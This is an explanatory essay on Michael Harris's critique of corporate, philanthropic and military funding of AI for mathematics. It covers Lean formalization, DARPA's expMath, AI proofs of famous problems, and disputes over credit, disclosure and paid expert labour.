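# Michael Harris's critique of tech money and institutional funding in AI for mathematics

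## Michael Harris and the money behind AI for mathematics

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University who wrote *Mathematics without Apologies*, a book on mathematics as a vocation. He also writes Silicon Reckoner, a free newsletter about, according to the tagline on Reletter, "what computers will do for, or to, mathematics and mathematicians". Technology companies now build software that finds and checks proofs, and philanthropists and government agencies also fund such software. Harris argues that these backers are steering mathematics toward their own ends, and that mathematicians should set the terms themselves.

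Harris has asked about motives for years. In slides for a course at Columbia University, he told students that the first question about any important social development should be *cui bono*, in whose interest? In the summer of 2023 he watched a three-day workshop of the US National Academies on AI and mathematical reasoning and graded the talks on five criteria. One was "context", which meant attention to the "deep motivations of governments and corporations". In July 2026 he recalled in Silicon Reckoner that the mathematicians had scored poorly on all five, while the computer scientists knew perfectly well that somebody was driving the technology. One speaker came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to US intelligence agencies and the military. According to beSpacific's excerpt from the New York Times article *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*, Harris was troubled that research mathematics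 might have different goals and values from the technology and defence industries. His paper *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, published in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society in spring 2024, criticised colleagues for ignoring the wider public debate about AI while they planned a mechanical future for their own subject.

### Formalization, Lean and AGI

Much of the philanthropic and public money goes into formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. An ordinary published proof is written in prose and symbols for specialists. Its author leaves out whatever a trained reader can fill in, and referees decide whether it is correct. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (Avigad, 2023) explains that mathematicians have known since the early twentieth century that they could instead write definitions and proofs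 in formal systems with exact grammars and rules. Programs called proof assistants now make this practical.

A textbook gives one line to the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal version first defines a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, it must then find a whole number whose double is a + b. That number is r + s, but the program accepts it only if a rule it already has allows r + r + s + s to be rewritten as (r + s) + (r + s), and research proofs contain thousands of such steps.

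The program can check an argument without using the meanings of its words. Harris illustrates this in "Knowledge Collapse", an essay published in Boston Review in June 2026, with an argument that has circulated in the profession: AI mastered the board game Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, therefore AI will master mathematics. Written in logical symbols, the argument fails whether the word is "mathematics" or "monkey", because no line states that what holds for one game holds for the others.

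The best-known case for formalizing proofs is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Hales completed the proof in 1998 with the help of a program of more than 100,000 lines. The referees gave up after years of work, but the *Annals of Mathematics* eventually published it anyway. In 2003 Hales began a project to formalize the entire proof, which his team finished in 2014. Formal checking certifies that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, a limitation Harris emphasizes.

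Lean is the most widely used language and program for formalization. Volunteers built its shared library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, which saves new projects from starting at the axioms. Lean belongs to a family of languages that originated outside mathematics departments. Following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, Harris points out that its precursors were used to verify software and hardware, and that industry has remained interested. Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, is also a senior scientist at Amazon's cloud computing arm. In *Verified Collaboration*, de Moura (2025) presents mathematics, software and AI as three areas where people need results they can trust.

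Lean also matters to AI developers because language models can produce endless fluent but wrong proofs, and a proof assistant can reject these without a human referee. Its library, Mathlib, gives developers a large body of correct mathematics to train models on. Funding for formalization therefore also supports AI development, whether or not the donor intends it to.

Beyond mathematics, the largest AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) describes them as believing that a machine that can prove theorems by strict deduction is well on the way to being able to reason about anything.

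### The philanthropic and public funds

The AI for Math Fund is the main source of philanthropic funding for AI in mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs funds for wealthy donors, runs it with money from the trading firm XTX Markets, which gave $9.2 million at the launch on 5 December 2024. In Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Renaissance's chief executive, Tom Kalil, said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant or "copilot" for mathematicians, like those programmers already had. He said it might help researchers make discoveries or make them itself. Irrera and Lee (2024) reported in *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Gives Millions to Make AI Better at Math* that grants would be up to $1 million over at most two years, and that the expert advisers included Terence Tao, the Fields medallist at UCLA.

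By the time Renaissance Philanthropy announced the first grants, on 17 September 2025, the sum had almost doubled to $18 million. It went to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. A further $13.5 million followed, with $10.5 million for a second round and $3 million for small grants and other support for the field. That brought the total to $31.5 million, including the original $9.2 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's release announcing the increase is dated 5 March 2025, almost certainly a mistake for 2026, since it refers to the first round's winners and gives a deadline of 30 March 2026 for new applications.

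The fund's stated purpose is to support work that would probably not happen otherwise and that no single university or company laboratory is likely to take on. The fund lists professional-quality open-source tools, larger and better datasets for training AI models, and software that mathematicians will find easy enough to adopt. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London is using a grant to build a public dataset of formalized statements from recent journal articles, as Jasutan reports in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*. A team at the University of Cambridge is working on more speculative new designs for AI models, which borrow from abstract branches of mathematics such as category theory and might one day improve on the copilot.

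XTX Markets, a patron of pure mathematics, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments. It trades over $250 billion a day and owns a research cluster of more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Its news page carries a Financial News headline about the firm "striking gold with Anthropic", a leading AI company. The page also has an announcement of £26 million for pure mathematics research in British universities, so the firm's giving extends beyond AI.

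Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX, made a separate gift of $10 million in 2025. Half went to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, to make the language easier to use and to let mathematicians move between formal and ordinary mathematics. The other half went to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* gives the purpose as better infrastructure and "key datasets" for future AI tools, which might discover theorems and solve problems in science, engineering and finance. Mathlib was receiving more contributions than its volunteers could handle, so a new Mathlib Initiative, housed at Renaissance Philanthropy, hires professional reviewers. The fund and the gift total $41.5 million, and the money comes from XTX and Gerko.

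Public money is also going to AI for mathematics. The US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research in mathematics, backs a new Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. In his Boston Review essay, Harris quotes the institute's aim to "empower mathematicians to take advantage of new technologies for mathematical reasoning" and cites the institute as a sign that funding agencies are encouraging the enthusiasts. In the same passage, he says the country lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to American graduate programmes.

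### DARPA's expMath

The most ambitious of the public programmes belongs to the US Department of War. Its research agency, DARPA, began soliciting proposals in spring 2025 for Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, which is to build an AI "co-author" for pure mathematics. (DARPA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

DARPA starts from the complaint that mathematics moves slowly, for two reasons. First, mathematicians have to find the right lemmas, which they do by experience and trial and error. A lemma is a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one, and a good lemma is useful again elsewhere. Second, proving the lemmas is slow and prone to error. When a gap turned up in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, the repair took more than a year.

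The programme sets its development teams two tasks. The first is decomposition, in which a system breaks a complex proof into reusable lemmas. The second, which DARPA calls "auto(in)formalization", is translating ordinary proofs into a formal language such as Lean and formal proofs back into prose. Translating back into prose matters because a proof that only a computer can follow is of limited use to a human co-author. If both worked, a system could propose intermediate results for an unproved theorem, try to prove each one until the checker accepted the proof, and return a proof that a mathematician can read.

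Eleven universities have development teams, including Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cornell and the University of California, Irvine, run the second technical area, which measures the systems against research papers and graduate textbooks. More than 130 people, including Fields medallists and Turing Award winners, attended the opening meeting in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2026. Five start-ups, among them Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc., presented their technology there.

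DARPA wants to work with mathematicians toward "fundamentally reshaping the practice of mathematics by mathematicians". Its *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025) portrays people who work alone or in small groups, prove things on chalkboards and publish in journals as the bottleneck. The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, gives continued American technological leadership as a reason to change this, and the announcement lists national security, medicine and cryptography among the fields that stand to gain. But the programme itself is limited to pure mathematics, and DARPA told proposers who asked about applications in software verification that these would not count.

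That answer comes from DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for prospective applicants in April 2025, and other answers in it fit poorly with the word "co-author". Asked how far tools should keep a human in the loop, the agency replied that the evaluations "will focus on fully automated systems". It was not studying how mathematicians and AI work together, and it wanted experiments with human subjects only to confirm that AI is faster than people. This doesn't necessarily mean that the finished product will leave mathematicians out, since a system working alone is much easier to score than a partnership. But a team under contract will tend to build for speed and independence, because the tests reward them.

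DARPA also ruled out the usual grants, under which researchers largely pursue their own proposals, and UCLA signed a $5 million contract instead. Wei Wang leads the project, and Tao is one of the investigators. He told UCLA that he was excited by the challenge of decomposing and formalizing proofs "at scale", and that this was "definitely a different type of project" from the pure mathematics he was used to. DARPA's FAQ gives no budget for the programme as a whole.

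### Harris's argument

Harris has written about the National Science Foundation's institute by name, but neither the AI for Math Fund nor expMath appears in the Boston Review essay, in his Columbia column of June 2026, or in the newsletter issues that set out his views on money most directly. One of those issues came out in December 2024, the month the fund opened. Another, from July 2026, recounts an angry exchange at "a DARPA meeting" between Jeremy Avigad and the head of a start-up, without naming the programme that called it. His argument therefore applies to the fund and expMath only by extension. It applies more directly to expMath than to the fund, a charity that pays for open tools and public data, because Harris objects outright to military ties. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, from August 2026, he declares himself convinced that formalized mathematics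 will accompany autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

He makes the case in essays rather than as a formal proof, but it comes down to five steps.

1. **Companies, investors and governments choose AI's direction.** Mathematicians tend to talk about AI as if it were weather. Harris replies, in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, that the agenda of the technology industry largely drives its development, and that venture capital and government contracts sustain the industry. In May 2026, in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, he endorsed another writer's way of putting it: the question is who owns AI, who controls its use and who profits.

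2. **What they want from mathematics is money, prestige and AGI.** Mathematics attracts them as the purest form of reasoning, and a famous theorem works like a trophy that brings in investors. Understanding, the thing mathematicians say they are after, has no commercial value on this account.

3. **Their money changes what mathematicians do and share.** Harris expects the industry to bring in "alien practices, like trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements", and to have the law on its side when it does. He also describes companies paying mathematicians by the hour to train AI models whose results the companies will own. He calls this alienated labour, Marx's term for work whose product and purpose belong to someone other than the worker.

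4. **Mathematics exists for shared human understanding.** A proof, a definition or a diagram counts as mathematics, for Harris, only if others can freely have it. He calls the discipline a gift economy: mathematicians give their results away, and nobody can own them. A correct theorem that leaves no one any wiser has missed the purpose.

5. **So mathematicians should set the terms.** If outsiders with other purposes are reshaping the practice, the people who know what it is for have to decide whether and how to use the technology. Harris speaks of the autonomy of mathematics, the ability of mathematicians to choose their own problems, standards and ways of sharing results, and he helped to draft the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 in its defence. He does not ask them to give up computers or public money. Among the work he approves of are a project with Swiss public funding and another that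 needed only a hundred lines of code and a laptop.

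## Why AI companies pursue famous mathematical problems

In May 2026, Harris quoted in Silicon Reckoner the computer scientist Cal Newport's remark that few markets are "smaller and less lucrative" than academic mathematics. Harris's Boston Review essay "Knowledge Collapse" gives two reasons why some of the world's richest companies pursue it anyway. They can use mathematics to build and test machines that reason, and solving its famous problems brings prestige.

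Harris writes that the companies trying to build AGI regard mechanizing reasoning as their main obstacle, so "solving" mathematics would bring them closer to a product they could sell for every other purpose. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a BlackRock summit in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like water or electricity.

Mathematicians usually say they are after understanding. Harris's example is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex values of s, all lie on one vertical line, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. This would imply that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible. Harris argues that computers have confirmed the hypothesis far more accurately than any physical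 theory behind modern technology has been confirmed, so a proof adds nothing for commercial purposes such as encryption. Most mathematicians already believe the hypothesis, but they want a proof because it can show why the hypothesis is true. Harris thinks the companies have no use for that explanation, since a machine can work without anyone worrying whether it understands what it is doing.

The distinction is hard to apply because, as Harris concedes, the philosophers who have recently tried to define mathematical understanding disagree with one another. Proofs that don't give people understanding also predate today's AI industry. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could personally understand an argument partly "hidden away in a box". Appel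 and Haken were university mathematicians and no company stood to gain from their proof, so an opaque proof is not by itself evidence of a commercial motive.

### The Millennium and Olympiad prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Harris remarks in Boston Review that one prize may be less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for that year, mostly on servers and data centres, or roughly $1.7 million every ten minutes. Not all of it was for AI, but Harris's comparison holds if at least 58% was, even without counting researchers' pay.

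At that scale the prize money can hardly be the attraction. Harris argues that proving a famous theorem brings a company prestige, or "cultural capital", which then attracts investment. He compares this prestige to that of the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to Google DeepMind's chief executive for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no figures connecting a theorem to money raised.

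In November 2023, XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AI for Math Fund, announced its $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. Half is for the first publicly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Up to $5 million more is for progress prizes. Winners must share their models publicly to collect.

Unlike a Millennium Prize, which rewards a theorem that nobody had proved before, the Olympiad Prize rewards a tool. The organizers test it on problems whose answers they already know, so a winning entry need not contain any new mathematics. That fits Harris's view that outsiders value mathematics as a test of reasoning. But the sharing rule means that a company can win only by giving the model away, which fits poorly with the idea that prizes help companies sell a product. Harris notes in the essay that DeepMind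 and OpenAI have used the student Olympiad to advertise their models, but he doesn't discuss XTX's prize there or in his May and June 2026 posts on the companies' motives.

### The Erdős announcement

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The counterexample took less than five pages, and OpenAI published it with comments from nine prominent mathematicians.

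Harris's post in Silicon Reckoner is subtitled "Another missed opportunity for mathematicians". He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that new stock-exchange rules would quickly bring such companies into the indices that pension funds follow. Mathematicians with pensions would share the losses as well as the profits. The week's news also covered a public backlash against AI. Harris searched the nine comments for any sign that their writers had noticed.

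Harris found only three passages worth quoting. Victor Wang came closest, asking whether mathematicians who post their work freely want AI companies to have it too, given the "potentially significant ensuing financial implications". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard warned that the announcement left out all the times AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. Tim Gowers mentioned in parentheses that solving many problems this way might be expensive and bad for the environment.

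The complaint is a little harsh on people whom a company had asked to comment on a piece of geometry. Wood's point also helps Harris more than he acknowledges, because an investor who sees only the successes will overestimate the product. Wood also took part in the debate. By October she belonged to an independent advisory group drawing up guidelines on mathematics and AI, and she told Tang and Zhao (2026), in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, that AI should increase human understanding, not replace it.

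Harris returned to the subject of money in June, in the Silicon Reckoner post *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. The journalist Kevin Hartnett had used the quoted phrase on a podcast, and Harris identified the force as market valuation. He wrote that it would keep shaking mathematics for as long as companies could build valuation from "whatever gets shaken out". In the same post he translated an interview with Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the Leiden Declaration. Portegies agreed that a solved problem is clever marketing, but thought that companies mainly want mathematics for training, because a model that improves at it also improves at reasoning in general.

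The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that needed only training material could use any large supply of problems with checkable answers and would have no reason to prefer famous ones or contact the press.

### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The Millennium problem about them is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it need not. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

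OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) traces the project to 1 September, when the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had a powerful new model in training, so they set it to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and later moved their effort to Navier–Stokes because that problem looked the most promising. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI says it released the result to report "the substantial progress of our AI models" and does not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

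OpenAI's work illustrates Harris's critique very well. The company took its main targets from a list of famous problems, started because of a rumour about a rival, spent several times the prize money and then declined the prize. It also says the world needs to know how fast AI is advancing, which is a fair reason to publish, but the announcement also serves as an advertisement.

The race rushed the rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had proved a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and were preparing a more elegant account. When word reached OpenAI, the pair brought their announcement forward. Buckmaster apologized for one of their three papers, which he said could "only be described as AI slop". He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work the pair had done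 using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" to see it solved. He considered the heroes to be Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams had built on.

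Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. In the text, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they call the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned". They write that famous problems have served as landmarks whose solutions were a sign of new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Solving the problem was a proxy for understanding. A company that uses such problems as benchmarks gets solutions without the understanding that used to develop around them, and mass-produced verdicts of true or false could "destroy fertile ground".

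This closely resembles Harris's contrast between reasoning and understanding, and the signatories include Pierre Deligne, whom Harris quotes in "Knowledge Collapse" on earning a living by playing. But the medallists don't mention investors or share sales, and their argument would hold even if the companies only wanted to measure their models. Tao's signature is especially significant because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao now calls the video "that infamous advertisement" and thinks the situation has become markedly worse.

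Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, replied the next day. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026), he accepts what the medallists say about the companies but disputes their description of mathematicians. They had called students and ideas their profession's most precious resources, which "we nurture with great care". Pachter responds with counterexamples from the study of fluid equations and nearby fields. Antisemitism kept Juliusz Schauder out of university posts in Poland, mathematicians abroad declined to help him after the Nazis came to power, and the Germans murdered him. Prospective employers told Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, that people did not hire women. Pachter adds that Berkeley's department lost an important federal grant because it mentored students poorly, and that only one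 of the 25 signatories is a woman.

Most of his examples are decades old, and they concern how mathematicians treated people more than whether they valued understanding. Still, they expose a weakness in Harris's argument. Harris tends to compare the conduct of companies with the ideals of mathematicians, but companies have ideals too, and OpenAI's post includes some. A fair comparison would look at the conduct of both, and judged that way, mathematics looks less like a community devoted to understanding and more like an ordinary profession with an unusually good purpose.

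### The Riemann hypothesis

In Boston Review, Harris named the Riemann hypothesis as the industry's symbolic target. Surge AI, which supplies training data, advertised on its website that it would recruit "the world's greatest minds" to teach AI systems to work on the hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a first attempt, in which an employee who was not a mathematician told Anthropic's model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, and presented the result as an example of how fast AI was progressing in mathematics.

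On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and independent checks confirmed it the next day. He released no ordinary paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Anthropic was in the middle of selling shares. Its filing was already public in October, when Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release could still do so after a missed revenue target. An amendment of 10 November, ten days before the announcement, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion of stock (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026).

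The coincidence is striking but proves little. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's letter dates the proof's completion to 16 November, so Anthropic had set its price range before the proof was complete. The company could still have chosen the day of the announcement with the sale in mind. Torres quotes Alpöge as writing that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. That may refer to the share sale or to something else. Alpöge's own motives are clearer. He describes the loss of "a principal guiding light" and his awe at the steps Claude suggested, and he could have loved the problem even if Anthropic valued the publicity.

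Harris wrote that many mathematicians imagined an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nightmare, a million-line proof that would mark the defeat of human understanding. The actual proof was 17 times that length. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Another edition, of 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 76,000-line version passed every check.

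The proof's length only stood in for the real fear, and both editions are still computer code. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Still, part of how the argument works is already known. Alpöge traces it to Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That method counts some zeros several times, which has no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers, and the new proof imitates it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A specialist can start from an idea like that. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it is impossible to say yet whether the proof contains other ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

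### Mixed motives

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its author's motives, so a commercial motive does not make a theorem less true. Mathematicians are ambitious too. In Silicon Reckoner, Harris himself quotes Arthur Jaffe's account of October 1994, when a new equation from physics set off a race and young mathematicians stayed up all night to announce results an hour before their competitors. In three weeks they rebuilt and extended ten years of theory, and the rivalry has not hurt the theory's reputation.

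A company's motives matter because they affect decisions such as which problems it attacks, when it publishes, whom it credits and how much effort it puts into explaining its results. Buckmaster's apology shows that a race made the write-up worse. In another case, the Navier–Stokes proof, the Lean version does not correspond to the written one, according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres summarizes. The Lean check therefore verifies the theorem, but not the written argument that people are trying to learn from.

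The dates of share sales are poor evidence of motive, since the large AI companies are nearly always raising money. Their choice of problems is more informative. OpenAI's sweep through the Millennium list looks like a pursuit of prestige. But in October it released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt. Few people outside mathematics could name any of them, so the release looks more like a demonstration of general ability. Candour about failures would count in a company's favour, because it is weak advertising. Wood found it lacking in the Erdős announcement, but Anthropic disclosed in August that Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis had all failed.

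The best evidence of a company's motives is what it does after the headlines, when somebody has to turn a checked proof into one that people can learn from. A company interested only in publicity could have stopped once the Lean community certified the Riemann proof. Anthropic's staff went on to shorten it, which suggests scientific interest, although a shorter proof is also easier to promote. Scott Aaronson expects the slower job of explaining the proof to take years, and it will bring far less attention.

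## How industry money changes mathematical work

Harris's longest example of the gift economy in mathematics, in Boston Review, starts with Zeno, who wondered how an arrow could pass through infinitely many stages and still arrive. Calculus supplied rules for adding infinitely many numbers. Studying such sums led Georg Cantor to set theory, and others went on from there to develop mathematical logic and the theory of computation, which made the technology industry possible.

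Trade secrets defeat the purpose of such a system because they keep ideas from spreading. A mathematician who signs a non-disclosure agreement can no longer freely discuss what she has learned.

Harris goes too far, though, in refusing to count as mathematics anything that others cannot freely share. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. His argument was mathematics even though the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three academics at MIT rediscovered the method in 1977 and published it, but their university also patented it, so people can make money from a mathematical idea. Harris's claim is more defensible if he means it as a description of how the profession normally works.

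Even in a gift economy, people expect something in return. In mathematics they expect credit, and citations lead to jobs and grants. Companies can break this arrangement by keeping their methods secret or by using other people's ideas without acknowledgement.

### Handshake AI's offer

In late January 2026, Handshake AI, a firm that recruits experts to train AI models, emailed the professors in Harris's department. It offered $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help a model read, interpret and summarize peer-reviewed papers. The work was to start as soon as 2 February and last until the end of the month, with an extension likely. Four weeks would have paid about $7,400 to $16,000.

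Harris calls this "a textbook case of alienated labor". The results belong to the firm that commissioned the project, and he presumes the experts never learn which firm that is. He compares the work to tagging images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people have earned less than $2 an hour. The professors would earn a hundred to two hundred times as much but have no more claim on the finished product.

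A mathematician who consults for a bank also gives up ownership of the results, often signs a non-disclosure agreement, and does alienated work by Marx's definition, as most employees do. But a consultant normally knows the client and can refuse a job after hearing what it is for. If Harris is right about the anonymity, Handshake's experts could not tell whether they were improving a search tool for scholars or a military product. They would also be training a system to do part of their own job.

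Marx was writing about people who must sell their labour to live. But a tenured professor can turn down Handshake's offer, and ten hours of work a week would leave plenty of time for research. A postdoc whose contract is about to end would find the same offer much harder to refuse, though Handshake was looking for senior researchers. Harris doesn't estimate how many mathematicians do this kind of work, so the example shows what the market offers but not how far it has changed the profession.

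### Aletheia, First Proof and hidden labour

Harris suspects that similar work contributed to results that companies attribute to machines alone. In March 2026 Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, proved a theorem in algebraic geometry, and the company presented the proof as completely autonomous. The article introducing Aletheia had 28 coauthors, about a quarter of them mathematicians. Commercial secrecy and non-disclosure agreements hide the details of its training. Harris asks how much of the autonomy comes from the work people did beforehand.

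The question is reasonable, but the author list doesn't show whether anyone steered the system towards a particular proof, because many people may build a system that afterwards works alone. A test called First Proof offered a chance to find out.

Avigad (2026) describes the first round in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had not published their proofs, each about five pages long, so a model could not look up the answers. Two commercially available models did badly. Developers then had until 13 February to try their own systems, and Aletheia solved six of the ten. According to Harris, the organizers criticised both OpenAI and DeepMind for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind especially for "undisclosed human guidance", which broke the rules. In June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform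 AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model in the second round also scored six out of ten.

Those scores are out of date now that AI has solved Millennium problems, but the complaint about disclosure still applies. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who helped write the Leiden Declaration, repeated it after OpenAI's Erdős announcement in May. In Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*, Ochigame objects that the company disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much human help a result needed.

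Tony Feng, who has extensive experience with the most advanced models, thinks people overestimate the role of deliberate training. In a private message that Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner, Feng writes that most academics who collaborate with AI companies only give feedback on the models or join in "side quests" for fun. When he trained models himself, he did not pass on any of his own expertise. He believes that, to a first approximation, mathematical ability arises from statistical pattern matching on a huge scale.

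Harris also mentions a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers rewarded a model for answers that a program could check. This kind of deliberate training depends more on problems with known answers than on professors. Harris concludes that only someone with subpoena power could settle the matter.

If Feng is right, the work of professors paid by the hour explains little of what the models can do. The models must then have learned their patterns elsewhere, and their training text includes a literature that mathematicians wrote and gave away. This is a more serious problem for a gift economy than Handshake's email, because AI companies did not have to hire or even ask anyone. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, quote a young mathematician who wants preprints to stay open to every reader but does not consent to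 AI companies training on them. The usual open licences make it hard to keep preprints open while excluding that use.

### Math, Inc. and the sphere-packing project

The best-documented clash between a company and a group of mathematicians concerns a theorem that nobody doubted. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that a known arrangement, the E₈ lattice, is the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Her proof relies on an earlier theorem that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. She constructed a "magic" function whose limit is π⁴/384, or about 25% of the space. The E₈ lattice fills exactly that much, so no packing can be denser.

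In early 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began to formalize the proof in Lean. Several others joined, most of them early in their careers. They wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that later projects could use, since Mathlib lacked much of the theory behind the magic function. In June 2025 they opened the project to the public.

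The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* gives the maintainers' account of what happened next. That autumn the start-up Math, Inc. got in touch and showed that its AI, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the formal proof, including a version of an integral that had held the team up for months. The company then fell silent until 29 January 2026, when its chief executive, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee. The next morning Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension eight first, and Han said Gauss had already finished it.

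Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the work took five days, when Hariharan's group had expected it to take six more months. The announcement credits the group's plan and code. It also says that after its first successes the company chose "a more ambitious goal", completing the rest of the project. Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch the start-up, gives a milder account in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. He says the company's small team had concentrated on improving its AI, tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and was "totally" surprised when the AI produced the whole proof. He admits that in the excitement they did not fully consider the consequences. Hariharan's group, for example, had set aside part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis.

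The accounts differ on how far the company planned the result, but in both, it did not warn the people whose project it was. Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, considers the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because the theorem was never in doubt. He reports that the team feared the company would declare the job done, leaving nobody with a reason to tidy the code. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, later cut to 60,000. Gauss's code needed tidying because it was repetitive and even included separate proofs of facts such as 4 = 2 + 2.

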